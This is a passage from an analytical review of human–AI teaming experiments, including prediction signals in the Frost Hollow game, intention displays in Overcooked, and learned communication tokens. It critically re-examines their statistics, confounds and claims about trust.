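The researchers compared the three kinds of help within each session using Friedman's test, which ranks results and does not assume they follow a normal curve. They then compared each pair with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, correcting for the number of comparisons. In the table, "trace" means the agent with the tile-coded trace. The p-values for pairs are corrected, and those marked "overall" come from Friedman's test.

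| | Fixed | Drift | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | No significant difference (overall p = 0.076) | No significant difference (overall p = 0.49) | No significant difference (overall p = 0.72) |
| Time exposed to the wind | Less than alone with the bit cascade (p = 0.043) and with the trace (p = 0.015) | No significant difference (overall p = 0.50) | Less with the trace than alone or with the bit cascade (both p = 0.028) |
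| Heat collected | No significant difference (overall p = 0.50) | Less with the trace than with the bit cascade (p = 0.021) | Less with the trace than alone (p = 0.015) or with the bit cascade (p = 0.033) |

Points are a coarse measure in this game. If the wind blows for 4 seconds in every 20, a five-minute trial contains four minutes of calm, which is enough sun for nine points at most, so saving a few seconds often doesn't change the score. Ten trials for each combination could easily be too few to detect a modest benefit, and in the fixed condition the average score was in fact slightly higher with either agent than without one. Even so, Pilarski and colleagues conclude from what they call preliminary experiments that this kind of signalling improves the timing decisions of both people and machines. For people, the evidence is that they spent less time exposed to the wind.

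In the random condition, the participant was more cautious with the trace agent. The wind caught him less, but he also collected less heat, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in his score.

The other two conditions are harder to interpret because the first calm of each trial was chosen at random, and its average length differed between agents. Pilarski and colleagues list the first calm of every trial. In the fixed condition, where the first calm sets the length of all the others, it averaged 15.0 seconds without an agent, 15.9 seconds with the trace and 17.4 seconds with the bit cascade. The participant therefore faced about a tenth fewer gusts with the bit cascade than alone, which would have reduced his exposure even if the agent had given no help. In the drift condition, the first calm averaged 14.3 seconds with the trace and 17.6 seconds with the bit cascade. Longer calms mean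 fewer walks to shelter, so this may be why he collected more heat with the bit cascade. The results from the random condition are the most dependable because all its trials began with a calm of 16 seconds and drew the rest from the same range.

### How soon the warnings became useful

The wind blows regardless of what the player does, so the researchers could measure how fast the agents learned without accounting for the participant's behaviour. With fixed timing, the trace agent gave reliably useful warnings after the second gust. The bit-cascade agent took until about the sixth or seventh gust, close to half of a five-minute trial. When the timing varied, both agents became less consistent, but the trace agent was still useful earlier and more often.

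The researchers counted a warning as useful if it came at least 0.89 seconds before the wind. Both papers give this as the time the participant needed to walk out at his average speed. But Pilarski and colleagues also give that speed as 0.89 metres per second, and the two figures do not fit the dimensions of the clearing. The wind reaches 1 metre from the centre, and the sunbeam has a radius of 0.165 metres. At 0.89 metres per second, the walk takes 1.12 seconds from the centre and 0.94 seconds from the edge of the sunbeam, so 0.89 seconds is too short from anywhere in the sunbeam. The researchers may have used the speed as a time by mistake, or they may have measured the walk differently from how they describe it.

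The error is small, but it makes the agents look useful slightly too early. The figure of 0.89 seconds also leaves out the participant's reaction time. If he took 0.3 seconds to notice the vibration and start moving, he needed a warning of between 1.2 and 1.4 seconds. A perfect agent with the game's settings would give him about 1.8 seconds, so the task would still be possible. The added reaction time would mostly affect warnings from early in a trial, when the agents were still learning to signal far enough ahead. The trace agent would almost certainly still be the faster of the two.

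### Whether he followed the signal

To see how the participant responded to each agent, the researchers measured the signal-to-exit interval, the time from the start of the agent's signal to the moment he left the sunbeam. The interval is negative if he left before the signal started.

He nearly always left after the trace agent's signal, and in the fixed condition he was doing so by the second or third gust. With the bit cascade, he was much more likely to leave before the signal, and in the fixed condition he seemed to rely entirely on his own timing. When the wind was irregular, he eventually left after either agent's signal, but more readily with the trace.

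The difference between the agents was highly significant in all three conditions. The tests overstate the certainty, because they treat every gust as independent even though gusts in the same trial share an agent and a wind pattern. It is also doubtful that the interval measures reliance, because it depends on when the agent signals as well as when the person moves. Suppose the participant ignores both agents and always moves 1.5 seconds before the wind arrives. If one agent signals 2 seconds ahead, the interval is +0.5 seconds, and if the other signals 1 second ahead, it is −0.5 seconds. He would appear to wait for the first agent's signal but not the second's, even though he behaved the same way with both.

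This explanation fits another result from the study. Relative to the wind, the participant left the sunbeam at about the same time with each agent. A few of the differences were statistically significant, but they were small compared with the variation from gust to gust, and Pilarski and colleagues doubt that they matter in practice. Most of the difference in the signal-to-exit interval may therefore come from when the agents signaled rather than when he left. Both papers warn that the interval alone cannot establish how he used the signals.

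The existing recordings might help to settle the question. The software ran prediction agents in the background of every trial, including those without a partner. For the trials without a partner, the researchers could calculate when a trace agent would have signalled and compare this with when the participant left. If he left after that moment just as often as he did when he could feel the signal, the interval would not measure reliance. They could also check whether, in the trials with an agent, he left later when its signal came later.

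Pilarski and colleagues describe a trial from the third session in which he had the bit-cascade agent and random wind. He relied on his own timing to leave the sunbeam until the fourth gust, when the agent gave its first useful warning. The agent then gave no reliable warning for five of the next six gusts, and the wind caught him several times. By the eleventh gust, he was leaving before the signal again, so early that he wasted a lot of sun. In a trial from the same session with the trace agent and fixed wind, the warnings were useful from the second gust onwards, and he gradually reduced the time he wasted outside the sunbeam to a small amount.

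The first of these trials looks like overtrust followed by a correction. The participant apparently began to rely on the agent after very little success, did badly as a result, and went back to counting. The researchers chose this as a typical difficult trial but do not report how often this sequence occurred.

### What the participant wrote

After each session, the participant wrote notes answering a list of questions, some from the colleague who would analyse the notes and some of his own. The notes covered whole sessions, not single trials, so his comments cannot be matched to a particular agent. The claim that he trusted the trace agent more is therefore based on his behaviour, combined with his general remarks about agents that learned quickly.

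He found counting tiring, partly because it needed his constant attention. Once he trusted an agent, he could let his mind wander and treat the vibration as a reminder to pay attention again. In some trials he stopped counting without deciding to. He would realise in the middle of a calm, with some panic, that he had forgotten to start, and then the signal would come in time. If this happened often, the agent reduced his effort, which his score did not measure and he did not rate on any workload scale.

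He may also have relied on the agents because he was bored. After the second session he wrote, "Another 8 sessions of this? Sigh." He thought he was too eager to leave the timing to the agent and stopped counting earlier than he should have. Pilarski and colleagues recognise that trust may have allowed him to stop counting, or that his wish to stop counting may have led him to trust the agent too soon. They think the two most likely developed together.

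The participant did not always treat the signal as an instruction to leave. At first he tried to work out which wind pattern he was facing, and he used the agent as an extra memory of what had happened so far. In later sessions he found this less important, and he learned roughly how long after the vibration the wind usually arrived and planned around that interval. He had known from the beginning how the agents worked, so this was a change in his practical understanding of the signal.

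Some signals came too late to act on, but he still used them to check his own timing. He called such a signal a "checksum", the computing term for a number used to detect errors in data. If he had left on his own count and the gap between the vibration and the wind was the same as usual, his count was probably right. If the gap had changed, he could adjust his count for the next gust. Brenneis and colleagues think this use is probably limited to people who know how such agents learn.

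Pilarski and colleagues use the same idea to explain why the wind caught him less with the bit cascade than alone in the fixed condition, even though he did not wait for the agent's signal. This is reasonable, but the bit-cascade trials also had fewer gusts. Comparing the time he lost per gust would help separate the two explanations.

Trust was the most prominent theme in the notes, but the participant was prompted to write about it. One question was whether he had worked the agent out or "just start[ed] to trust it". Another, which he had written himself, was when trust had developed quickly, and he answered, "when it learned fast". He was also one of the study's authors and knew that one agent learned faster than the other, so he could easily have anticipated this conclusion. The researchers acknowledge as a further limitation that the colleague who analysed the notes knew him well.

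### Early usefulness and final accuracy

Brenneis and colleagues suggest that fast learning matters more than accuracy in building trust. The bit cascade eventually predicts the wind more accurately, but the participant seemed to prefer the agent that was useful sooner. They offer this as a hypothesis for a larger study and say that a single expert participant cannot establish it.

The study's most striking evidence comes from the participant's gambles. Sometimes the agent signalled when his gauge was almost full, and he stayed in the sunbeam to finish filling it before the wind arrived. In the recordings, he collected a point between the signal and the wind 14 times, 13 of them with the trace agent.

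These gambles required considerable confidence. Suppose that he has *h* units of heat when the signal comes and still has time to escape. If he leaves, he keeps the *h* units. If he stays, he either fills the gauge and exchanges its 5 units for a point, or he is too slow and the wind takes everything. Let *p* be the probability that the gauge fills in time. On average, staying is better only if

$$5p > h, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{h}{5}$$

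He could see the gauge only once it reached 4.5 units, so gambling while he could see it filling made sense only if he was at least 90% sure of winning. At 4.8 units, he would have needed to be 96% sure. Exceptions include the last seconds of a trial, when any heat he had not exchanged was about to become worthless. He may also have gambled because it was more exciting than leaving. But if he was playing for points, most of these decisions suggest that he trusted his knowledge of the agent's timing.

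They are much weaker evidence that he trusted one agent more than the other. The gauge takes 2.7 seconds to go from 4.5 to 5 units. With a 3-second warning, he can win the gamble whenever the gauge is visible at the signal. With a 1-second warning, he can win only if the gauge has already reached about 4.8 units. As Brenneis and colleagues caution, the trace agent reliably gave more notice than he needed, so he had more chances to win with it. The count of 14 also includes only successful gambles, because a failed one produces no point. A fairer comparison would include every signal that came while the gauge was almost full and show how often he stayed with each agent.

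The participant took more risks with the trace agent when his gauge was almost full, but he was more cautious with it overall. Brenneis and colleagues find this caution harder to reconcile with his gambles, and propose that trust let him choose between caution and risk according to the situation. Longer warnings could also explain both behaviors, and more simply. An early signal may have usually made him leave early, so that he collected less sun but avoided the wind, and occasionally given him time to finish a point. The gambles were rare among the more than 400 gusts he faced with the trace agent, so they would have had little effect on the overall pattern.

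Even if he did trust the trace agent more, the comparison cannot show that early usefulness was the reason. The trace agent learned faster, gave longer warnings and coped better when a gust came unusually late. Because each trial ended after about 15 gusts, learning faster also meant that it gave more useful warnings in total. A person who weighed early and late warnings equally would therefore also have come to trust it more. In the trial with the late first warning, the participant apparently started to follow the bit-cascade agent after it had failed three times, which suggests that a poor start need not prevent reliance.

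To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could script two agents that each miss five of 15 gusts, with one missing them at the start of the trial and the other at the end. Both agents would need to give equally long warnings for the other ten gusts, and the researchers would need to measure trust at the same points in each trial. If people still trusted the second agent more after both had missed five, that would mean early experience has a lasting influence. This experiment would separate the effect of when the failures happen from the effect of how many there are, but it would not show how people respond to an agent they know is learning.

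Pilarski and colleagues suggest that future work could try a learned agent that changes the width of its time bins as it learns. It could start with wide bins to give useful warnings early, then switch to narrower ones for accuracy. This might remove the need to choose between the two agents in the pilot, but changing the bins could shift the timing of the signal after the person had got used to it.

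No follow-up of the Frost Hollow study with inexperienced participants appears to have been published. Parker, who analysed the notes in the pilot, included the pilot as a chapter of his 2024 dissertation, but the next chapter reports the experiment with the robot hand and plastic cups, not a larger version of the game. Newcomers in that experiment tolerated the hand's early failures, which is some evidence against a strong effect of first impressions, but the experiment did not compare a fast learner with a slow one. Its participants could also watch the cup, while a Frost Hollow player can only fall back on counting when the agent fails.

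## Experiments in which the agent shows its intentions or its guess about the partner

In several controlled experiments, some agents showed what they were about to do and others showed what they had guessed about their partner's goal or reliability, instead of predicting events in the world. The experiments had between 12 and 279 participants. Unlike the agent in the winter clearing, none of these agents learned its predictions from scratch during the task, so the results are mainly evidence about sharing predictions rather than learning them.

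### Intentions in a shared kitchen

In the Overcooked experiment by Le Guillou and colleagues, a scripted agent showed its intentions to half of the 60 participants. In each 50-second game, the participant and the agent had to complete as many listed recipes as possible together.

The display showed three levels of intention, which the researchers took from the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie. Distal intentions concern the overall goal, proximal intentions concern what to do now to reach it, and motor intentions concern the movement itself. In the kitchen, these are roughly the recipe, its next step and the next move. The researchers expected this information to improve both the score and trust.

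| Measure | Group that saw the intentions | p |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent | Higher | 0.028 |
| Perceived contribution of the agent | Higher | 0.019 |
| Perceived fluency | Higher, but not significantly | 0.056 |
| Score | No significant difference | 0.370 |
| Key presses | Fewer | 0.046 |

A fourth rating, of how well the two worked as partners, did not differ significantly. The effect on trust was moderate. Assuming 30 people in each group, the reported test statistic implies about a 64% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the intentions rated trust higher than a randomly chosen person who did not (counting ties as half). Neither of the two significant differences would remain significant after a strict correction for testing four scales, which would require a p-value below 0.0125.

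The result for the score is also uncertain. With 30 people per group, a difference must be at least about 0.7 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so this one could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

People who saw the intentions pressed fewer keys but performed about as many useful actions. Le Guillou and colleagues conclude that these people acted more efficiently and were more willing to coordinate. However, they did not make more dishes. They may have spent the time they saved by pressing fewer keys reading the display or waiting for the agent to do what it had announced. The recordings could help distinguish these explanations, because a player waiting for the agent should pause mostly when the agent is about to act nearby.

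### Whether the extra trust was warranted

The display did not change how well the agent cooked, so both groups should have trusted its cooking equally. The extra trust was an improvement only if people who could not see the agent's intentions trusted it too little.

Scores tended to be lower when the agent contributed more. Le Guillou and colleagues think this suggests that people did better by acting individually than by trying to coordinate with the agent. But a helpful agent could produce the same pattern. Suppose the agent always performs 10 useful actions per game, while a slow player performs 10 and a fast player performs 20. The agent's share is 50% with the slow player and 33% with the fast one, and the fast player scores more even though the agent did the same amount for both. Comparing these games with games that people played alone would show whether the agent helped or hindered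 them.

*Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation*, by Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari, provides stronger evidence in a follow-up experiment. In this version, 68 new participants could also pass items to the agent. Those who saw its intentions devoted a larger share of their actions to passing items (p = 0.003) and again reported more trust (p = 0.047), but their scores were significantly worse. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the group with the display is unlikely to have had weaker players.

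Berberian and colleagues attribute the result to the agent's play, which was so poor that giving it more work would lower the score. This is plausible, but the experiment did not separate the effect of passing items on the score from the effect of reading the display. If their explanation is right, the display led people to rely on the agent more than its ability justified.

The extra trust may still have been partly warranted, because people who saw the agent's intentions had better grounds for predicting what it would do next. They had no new reason to think it was a good cook, however, and an overall trust score combines judgements of predictability and skill.

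To test calibration, researchers could repeat the experiment with a good planner and a bad one. A display that helps people judge the agent should raise trust in the good planner and lower it in the bad one. If trust rises in both, people are responding to the agent's communication regardless of how well it plays.

In a third experiment, with 100 participants, the display may have improved some judgements. In half of the games, only the participant could reach certain ingredients, so the agent could not complete the recipes alone. People who saw the agent's intentions felt more responsible for the result in these games. Their sense of control also matched events more closely, rising in successful games and falling when the interaction went badly. Berberian and colleagues give no test statistics for these findings in their short report.

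### Showing a guess about the person's goal

In the *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* experiment, the partner had to guess the participant's goal, rather than the other way round. The participant controlled a "worker" who had to reach one of several numbered stations, and a "fetcher" had to bring the right tool there. The fetcher had to infer the station from the worker's movements. The score was the number of steps until the fetcher joined the worker, so a good route was short and revealed the goal early.

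The fetcher used a fixed rule and did not learn how individual players moved. Whenever the worker moved away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. It committed to a station when that station's probability exceeded 0.95.

Suppose there are two stations, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5. The worker takes one step away from A and towards B. The probability of A falls from 0.5 to 0.025 before rescaling, and the probability of B becomes

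$$P(B)=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.025}\approx 0.952$$

This is just above 0.95, so the fetcher commits to B after one step. If the step was a mistake and the worker steps back, both probabilities return to 0.5. A second step towards A then makes the fetcher commit to A.

With four stations, each starting at a probability of 0.25, a step away from three of them raises the fourth's probability only to 0.87. The fetcher needs another such step, which raises it to 0.993. If a step leads away from only two stations, the other two tie at about 0.476. The fetcher then moves in a direction that suits both, if there is one, or waits.

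These probabilities come from the chosen multiplier of 0.05, not from data on how people walk. If a player takes a detour around an obstacle, the fetcher may therefore commit to the wrong station and assign it as high a probability as if the player had taken a direct route. Showing players which goals the fetcher still treats as possible could help them notice and correct such errors.

The researchers recruited 313 people online and kept 279 after removing incomplete data, failed attention checks and outliers. One group always saw which goals the fetcher considered possible, another could see them by pressing a button, and a third never saw them. Everyone played each of four increasingly difficult scenarios three times.

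The groups did not differ significantly in steps (p = 0.965), time (p = 0.928), satisfaction (p = 0.11) or workload on the NASA-TLX (p = 0.235). The result for steps is more informative than the score result from the cooking game because this study was much larger. With about 93 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between two groups, so a large benefit from the display is unlikely, at least in this game.

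Among participants who had the button, those who pressed it more often did not perform significantly better or report significantly greater satisfaction. One person in a pilot study saved the button for when it might be necessary, although there was no penalty for using it. This experiment provides no clear evidence that people value access to information they do not look at, though they may.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that sharing the fetcher's guess improved how people perceived the collaboration. They base this on a thematic analysis of written answers, done with the language model ChatGPT-4o. For example, 36% of people without the display reported confusion about the fetcher's behaviour, while 49% of those who always saw its guesses described deliberately trying to influence it. In the group with the button, 40% described understanding the fetcher's logic in ambiguous situations,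 but 45% still complained of inefficiency or a lack of responsiveness.

The researchers prompted the model to look for differences between the groups, which makes it more likely to find differences that are due to chance. The first author checked the themes, but the paper reports no independent coding and no statistical tests of these percentages. The researchers could shuffle the group labels and rerun the analysis several times to see how often the model finds equally large differences. The paper also claims that sharing the guess fosters trust, but the study had no trust questionnaire.

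The written answers may be better evidence of understanding. Half of the people who always saw the possible goals correctly described the fetcher as waiting until it was more confident. In the group without the display, 40% described its behaviour as random or inefficient. The display should help most when the fetcher stands still, because people then can't use its movements to tell which goals it is considering. The paper reports no prediction test that could confirm this.

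### Telling people how far the agent trusts them

An agent can also share its estimate of how reliable its partner is. Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested this with 120 people in a simulated search-and-rescue mission (*How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, 2025). Each participant and a robot had ten minutes to find six victims, clear obstacles and bring the victims to safety. Some of the work required both partners.

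The robot kept separate estimates of the person's competence and willingness for searching, clearing obstacles and rescuing. Its trust in the person for each task was the sum of the two estimates, limited to a range from −1 to 1. All estimates started at 0 and changed by fixed amounts after certain events. If the person reported a critically injured victim and the robot found nobody there, both estimates fell by 0.4. One false report would lower trust from 0.5 to −0.3, leaving aside a further adjustment for the person's likely preferences. The robot called such a report a lie in one of its messages, but the estimates fell by the same amount if the person had only been mistaken about which room the victim was in.

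The researchers tested five ways for a robot to share these estimates and compared each with a baseline robot that gave only ordinary messages about the mission. Participants rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings that differed significantly from the baseline robot's.

| What the robot shared | Trust in the robot | Satisfaction | Robot's estimate of the person's competence |
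|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages only | 3.66 | 3.79 | 0.66 |
| Short explanations whenever its trust changed | 4.12 | 4.41 | 0.80 |
| A live bar chart without explanations | Not significant | Not significant | 0.80 |
| Live charts with explanations | 4.24 | 4.31 | Not significant |
| Occasional summaries in text | 4.09 | 4.51 | Not significant |
| Occasional charts with explanations | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.82 |

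All four versions with explanations increased trust and satisfaction, while the bar chart alone did not. However, the bar chart did not differ significantly from the versions with explanations, so the experiment does not show that explanations work better. A different student built each version, and the versions varied in several ways. The short explanations also thanked people for helping, so people may have been responding partly to politeness.

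The robot's higher estimate of people's competence is weak evidence that they performed better. Its trust in them rose when they announced where they were going to search, asked for help or agreed to come. A participant who saw this could learn to send more of these messages without rescuing anyone faster. Centeio Jorge and colleagues also suggest that people may have used the robot's feedback to decide how to behave. The estimate therefore partly measures how well people learned the robot's scoring rule. People's compliance with the robot's suggestions, which the researchers considered a possible sign that people trusted it, did not differ significantly between conditions.

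The robot's feedback was mostly positive because participants' behavior generally met its criteria. The experiment therefore shows little about how people respond when an agent tells them it does not trust them. This case is arguably more important, since an agent with low trust in a person may take over a task the person wants to do. The participants also came from the researchers' networks, and most were young and had a background in computer science.

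### A language model that reasons about its partner

People and agents can both form ideas about what the other is thinking, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. It is mutual when both partners use it. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied it using a version of Overcooked in which a person and an agent make burgers. They recruited 80 people and analysed data from 68.

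The agent combined hand-written rules with GPT-4o mini, a language model. The rules handled routine cooking, because the language model was too slow to choose every movement. Every 25 time steps, the model could add urgent actions or change which order to prioritise. In half of the games, the agent also had a theory-of-mind module. Every 75 steps, this module wrote a short description of the person's habits from the game's history, such as a preference for orders that were about to expire. The agent used this description when choosing its actions and messages, so it could adapt during a game even though the language model did not change.

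Participants played three games with each version of the agent, without knowing how the versions differed. The researchers also varied who could send messages. Participants chose from 11 prepared messages, while the agent wrote its own messages of fewer than ten words each. The table shows the average of each participant's best score.

| Who could send messages | People | Without the module | With the module |
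|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| The person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| The agent | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module had no significant effect on the score. Zhang and colleagues report that communication did, and that scores were highest when nobody could send messages. Groups with no messages scored about 15 points more than groups with messages in both directions, a difference equal to the value of the lowest-scoring burger.

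People had to take a hand off the keyboard controls or interrupt their play to click a message, and most sent fewer than one per game. But clicking cannot explain why the group in which only the agent sent messages scored about 10 points lower on average than the group without messages. Participants in the agent-only group said it was hard to pay attention to the messages and that they focused on what the agent was doing instead. The groups were small and scores commonly varied by 20 to 30 points between people, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

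The agent's messages may also have been less reliable than the intentions shown in the earlier cooking experiments. According to the paper's equation, the language model wrote each message from the recent history, its description of the person and its general guidelines. The plan that controlled the agent was not a separate input, so a message such as "I will prepare the lettuce burger" could differ from what the agent then did. The study did not measure how often this happened. Some participants found the messages useful for avoiding work the agent was already doing.

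The module did not improve the score, but people felt the agent understood them better when it had the module. This effect was fairly small (0.34 standard deviations), and the effect on how well they felt they understood the agent was even smaller (0.18). People felt better understood even in the group without messages, so an agent can apparently give this impression by adapting its actions, without displaying its guess about the person.

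The module appeared more useful with a software partner. In ten games with a fixed software partner, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues call this improvement significant, but the scores varied so much that a standard t-test on the reported averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.12. If the improvement is real, it may have disappeared with people because they adapt too. A person who notices that the agent keeps fetching bread can switch to chopping lettuce, so the team may coordinate well even without the module.

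### Suggestions that a person can approve

In another experiment, sharing a plan coincided with better performance, but the robot also took over part of the work. In *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020) studied 12 experts who controlled a two-armed robot from another room. Six had experience in bomb disposal, and the other six had controlled robots for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's team in a robotics competition. Each expert completed three tasks twice with each of four control methods. One task was to open a cabinet and press a button inside.

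In two of the methods, the operator moved a small replica of the robot's arms by hand, and the robot copied the movements. One provided ordinary camera views, and the other added a three-dimensional view. In the third method, the operator used a screen to drag the robot's virtual hands to a target. The computer then calculated a path and animated it, and the robot moved only after the operator approved the path.

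The fourth method used the same screen, but the robot also suggested where its hands should go next. It had learned the steps of each task from a human demonstration before the experiment and did not learn more during it. The operator could watch each suggestion as often as necessary, then approve it or reject it and set a different target.

Operators were significantly faster with suggestions than when they used the same screen without them (p < 0.0001). With suggestions, they took about as long as when they moved the robot directly, but had fewer collisions and reported less workload. They also rated the collaboration higher with suggestions, in ratings that included whether the system was trustworthy. Without suggestions, the bomb-disposal experts were significantly slower on the screen than the competition team, who had used similar software before, but with suggestions the two groups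 did not differ significantly.

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* cites the later journal version of this work as evidence that sharing intentions increases trust without significantly improving performance. The results in the 2020 preprint do not fit this description. They also do not isolate the effect of sharing intentions, because operators saw the planned movement with both screen-based methods. The main difference between those methods was whether the robot or the person chose the target, so the improvement is evidence for suggestions that save a person work. Isolating the effect of the preview would require comparing the same suggestions with and without it.

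### Why trust and performance separate

People may gain nothing from a display because they can already see what they need, have no time to read the display, or would do better without the agent's help. The reason depends on the kind of team. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted the studies in 53 papers into five types of team and questioned whether findings from one type apply to another. For example, a cook with an equally mobile partner, a worker waiting for a tool and an operator approving a robot's plans have different reasons to use the information they receive.

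| | Another source of the information | Time to read it | Value of relying more on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues, passing items | The agent's movements, in part | Little | Probably negative |
| *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* | The fetcher's movements, in part | Ample | The fetcher is essential |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent's actions | Little | Unknown |
| Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues | None for the robot's next target | As much as the operator wants | Positive |

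The most convincing explanation for the result with the fetcher is that the display gave players little new information that would change their route. They already knew their own goal and could see the fetcher move towards a tool. They also played each scenario three times, which gave them a chance to find a better route without the display. By contrast, early vibration did help in Parker's 2019 experiment, where people could neither see nor hear the robot arm. But the display in the cooking game cannot have been completely redundant, because people who saw it passed more items to the agent.

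Time pressure is most plausible as an explanation for the burger experiment, where participants said they found it hard to follow the messages while cooking. It is less convincing for the fetcher, because the score counted steps instead of seconds, so people could stop to look at the display without hurting their score. The researchers suggest that people may have been briefly overloaded at critical moments, which a questionnaire at the end would miss. That is possible, but the groups took almost exactly the same time, so there is no sign that people stopped to work out what the display meant.

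Of the three explanations, only the possibility that people would do better alone can readily explain why more cooperation came with a lower score. Even if the display is clear and people understand exactly what a weak agent plans to do, their score can still fall when they help it. This explanation fits the cooking experiment in which people passed items, but it cannot apply to the worker, who could not finish without the fetcher.

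Trust can rise in all of these situations because people do not base it only on the score. They may like knowing what the agent will do, feeling that it takes them into account, or being thanked. These are reasonable grounds for preferring to work with an agent, but not for giving it more work.

Researchers could test the three explanations in the same kitchen, because each predicts a different result. If the display adds too little information, it should become more useful when a wall hides the agent from view. If people lack time to read it, letting them pause the game should help. If the agent is the problem, the extra cooperation should raise the score once a better cook replaces it. Each change would also need to be tested without the display, because a pause or a better partner would probably raise the score anyway.

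## Experiments with agents that learned their own code or conventions

In most of the experiments so far, a designer decided what each signal meant, either through a fixed signalling rule or through icons that showed a scripted agent's intentions. When agents develop their own code while learning a task together, people who join later have to work out what the signals mean.

### Why outsiders may not understand a learned code

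Researchers often train agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies earn a reward for doing well together, whichever signals they use. Suppose one agent has to direct another to one of nine places using one of nine numbered tokens. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to pair the tokens with the places, and all work equally well. The agents settle on one largely by chance, so an agent that learned separately will probably use a different one.

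The effect can be large in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players communicate through restricted hints. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, by Siu, Peña and colleagues, lists published scores for learned agents, out of 25. One agent averages 24.0 points with a copy of itself but 3.0 with partners it had not trained with. Another falls from 22.7 to 1.0. Test conditions varied between studies, but that is unlikely to explain such large drops.

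A code can also be hard to read because the agents rely on memory. Karten, Tucker and colleagues trained simulated cars to cross a junction without seeing one another in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022). The cars tended to announce themselves on arrival and then send useful messages only at a few key points. At least 30% of all messages contained no information, so someone who joined late would learn little from them.

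### Arbitrary tokens and prototypes

Agents commonly use one-hot tokens, which are lists of numbers with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. With three tokens, these are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Any two are √2 apart, so the distances don't show which tokens have similar meanings.

In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) let agents learn the numbers that make up each token. An agent still chooses from a fixed number of tokens, called prototypes, but training can move each one closer to or further from the others. Prototypes with similar meanings tend to move together if the researchers add random noise to the messages and give partial credit for near misses. The noise makes the listener confuse neighbouring prototypes, and these mistakes lose the least credit when the neighbours have similar meanings.

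Tucker and colleagues illustrate this with three meanings, where confusing the first two doesn't reduce the reward. If the first two share the token (1, 1, 0), their distance from the third, (0, 0, 1), is √3 instead of the √2 between one-hot tokens, and the average reward in a simulation rises from 0.91 to 0.96. One-hot tokens can be the best choice when every meaning is equally common and every mistake reduces the reward equally.

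### Reading an unlabelled token

Tucker and colleagues tested whether people could interpret prototypes. They trained five pairs of agents to communicate about photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The agents received full credit for identifying the right picture, three-quarters credit for confusing two animals or two vehicles, and none for confusing an animal with a vehicle.

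Online workers then saw a map with eight labelled tokens and one unlabelled token. They had to decide whether the unlabelled token referred to a picture of an animal or a picture of a vehicle. 253 workers gave 2,093 valid answers. Some workers saw a comparison map made with BERT, a language model that represents related words with similar numbers.

On average, people chose correctly 70% of the time with the agents' maps and 66% with the BERT map, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the maps was not significant (p = 0.073). People scored between 70% and 79% with four of the trained models but only 49% with the fifth.

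The fifth model's training never reached a high reward, and its animal and vehicle tokens had not separated, so it is not an example of a private code that worked well for the agents. A designer could have noticed this and discarded the model before anyone used it. Excluding that model, people read the prototypes significantly better than the BERT map (p < 0.0001). This comparison is a reasonable guide to how readable a successfully trained code is, but it does not show how often training succeeds.

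The test was also fairly easy, because people only had to see whether the token lay among the animals or the vehicles, a distinction the researchers had built into the reward. People might find it much harder to recognise a distinction the agents had learned without such a reward, or to tell a cat token from a dog token.

### Using the tokens in a team

Karten and colleagues tested whether people could use prototypes in a joint task. A parent searches a 9 × 9 grid for a lost child, and the child can send one of nine numbered tokens to indicate its location. Software agents had learned the code through self-play. Each prototype stood for a patch of the grid, and prototypes that were close together usually stood for patches that were also close together.

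Each person played 20 rounds as the child and 20 as the parent, with a software agent in the other role. As the child, the person chose a token and then watched a replay of the parent's route. As the parent, the person saw the child's token and searched with the arrow keys. Nobody explained the tokens, so people had to learn what they meant from what happened.

Everyone saw the tokens in the same arrangement on the screen. For the prototype group, neighbouring tokens referred to nearby places. For the one-hot group, the researchers shuffled the meanings differently for each person, so a token's position gave no clue to its meaning. They recruited 106 people and kept 76 after removing those who did not finish the session or failed attention checks.

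| | Prototypes | One-hot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps, both roles | 12.74 | 13.64 | p = 0.017 |
| Steps with the person as child | 13.09 | 14.54 | p = 0.001 |
| Steps with the person as parent | About 12.4 | About 12.7 | Not significant |
| Correlation between round and response time, person as child | −0.24 | −0.08 | No test reported |

The two averages for the parent role are calculated from the rows above, assuming both roles count equally. Most of the benefit came when the person sent the token. Karten and colleagues suggest that people in the parent role kept exploring when a message was useless, while the software parent did not, so a poor message did more harm when a person sent it.

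They also conclude that people learned the prototypes faster than the one-hot tokens, based on response times that fell more clearly over the rounds. But both trends are weak. Round number accounts for about 6% of the variation in response time with prototypes and less than 1% with one-hot tokens. Faster choices also may not be better ones, and the teams' scores did not visibly improve with practice.

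The prototype group may have needed fewer steps because its mistakes added fewer extra ones. Someone who chose the token next to the right one would usually send the parent to a nearby patch, while with shuffled meanings the same mistake could send the parent to the far side of the grid. Prototypes could therefore have improved the score even if people learned them no faster. The researchers could check this by counting how often each group chose exactly the right token.

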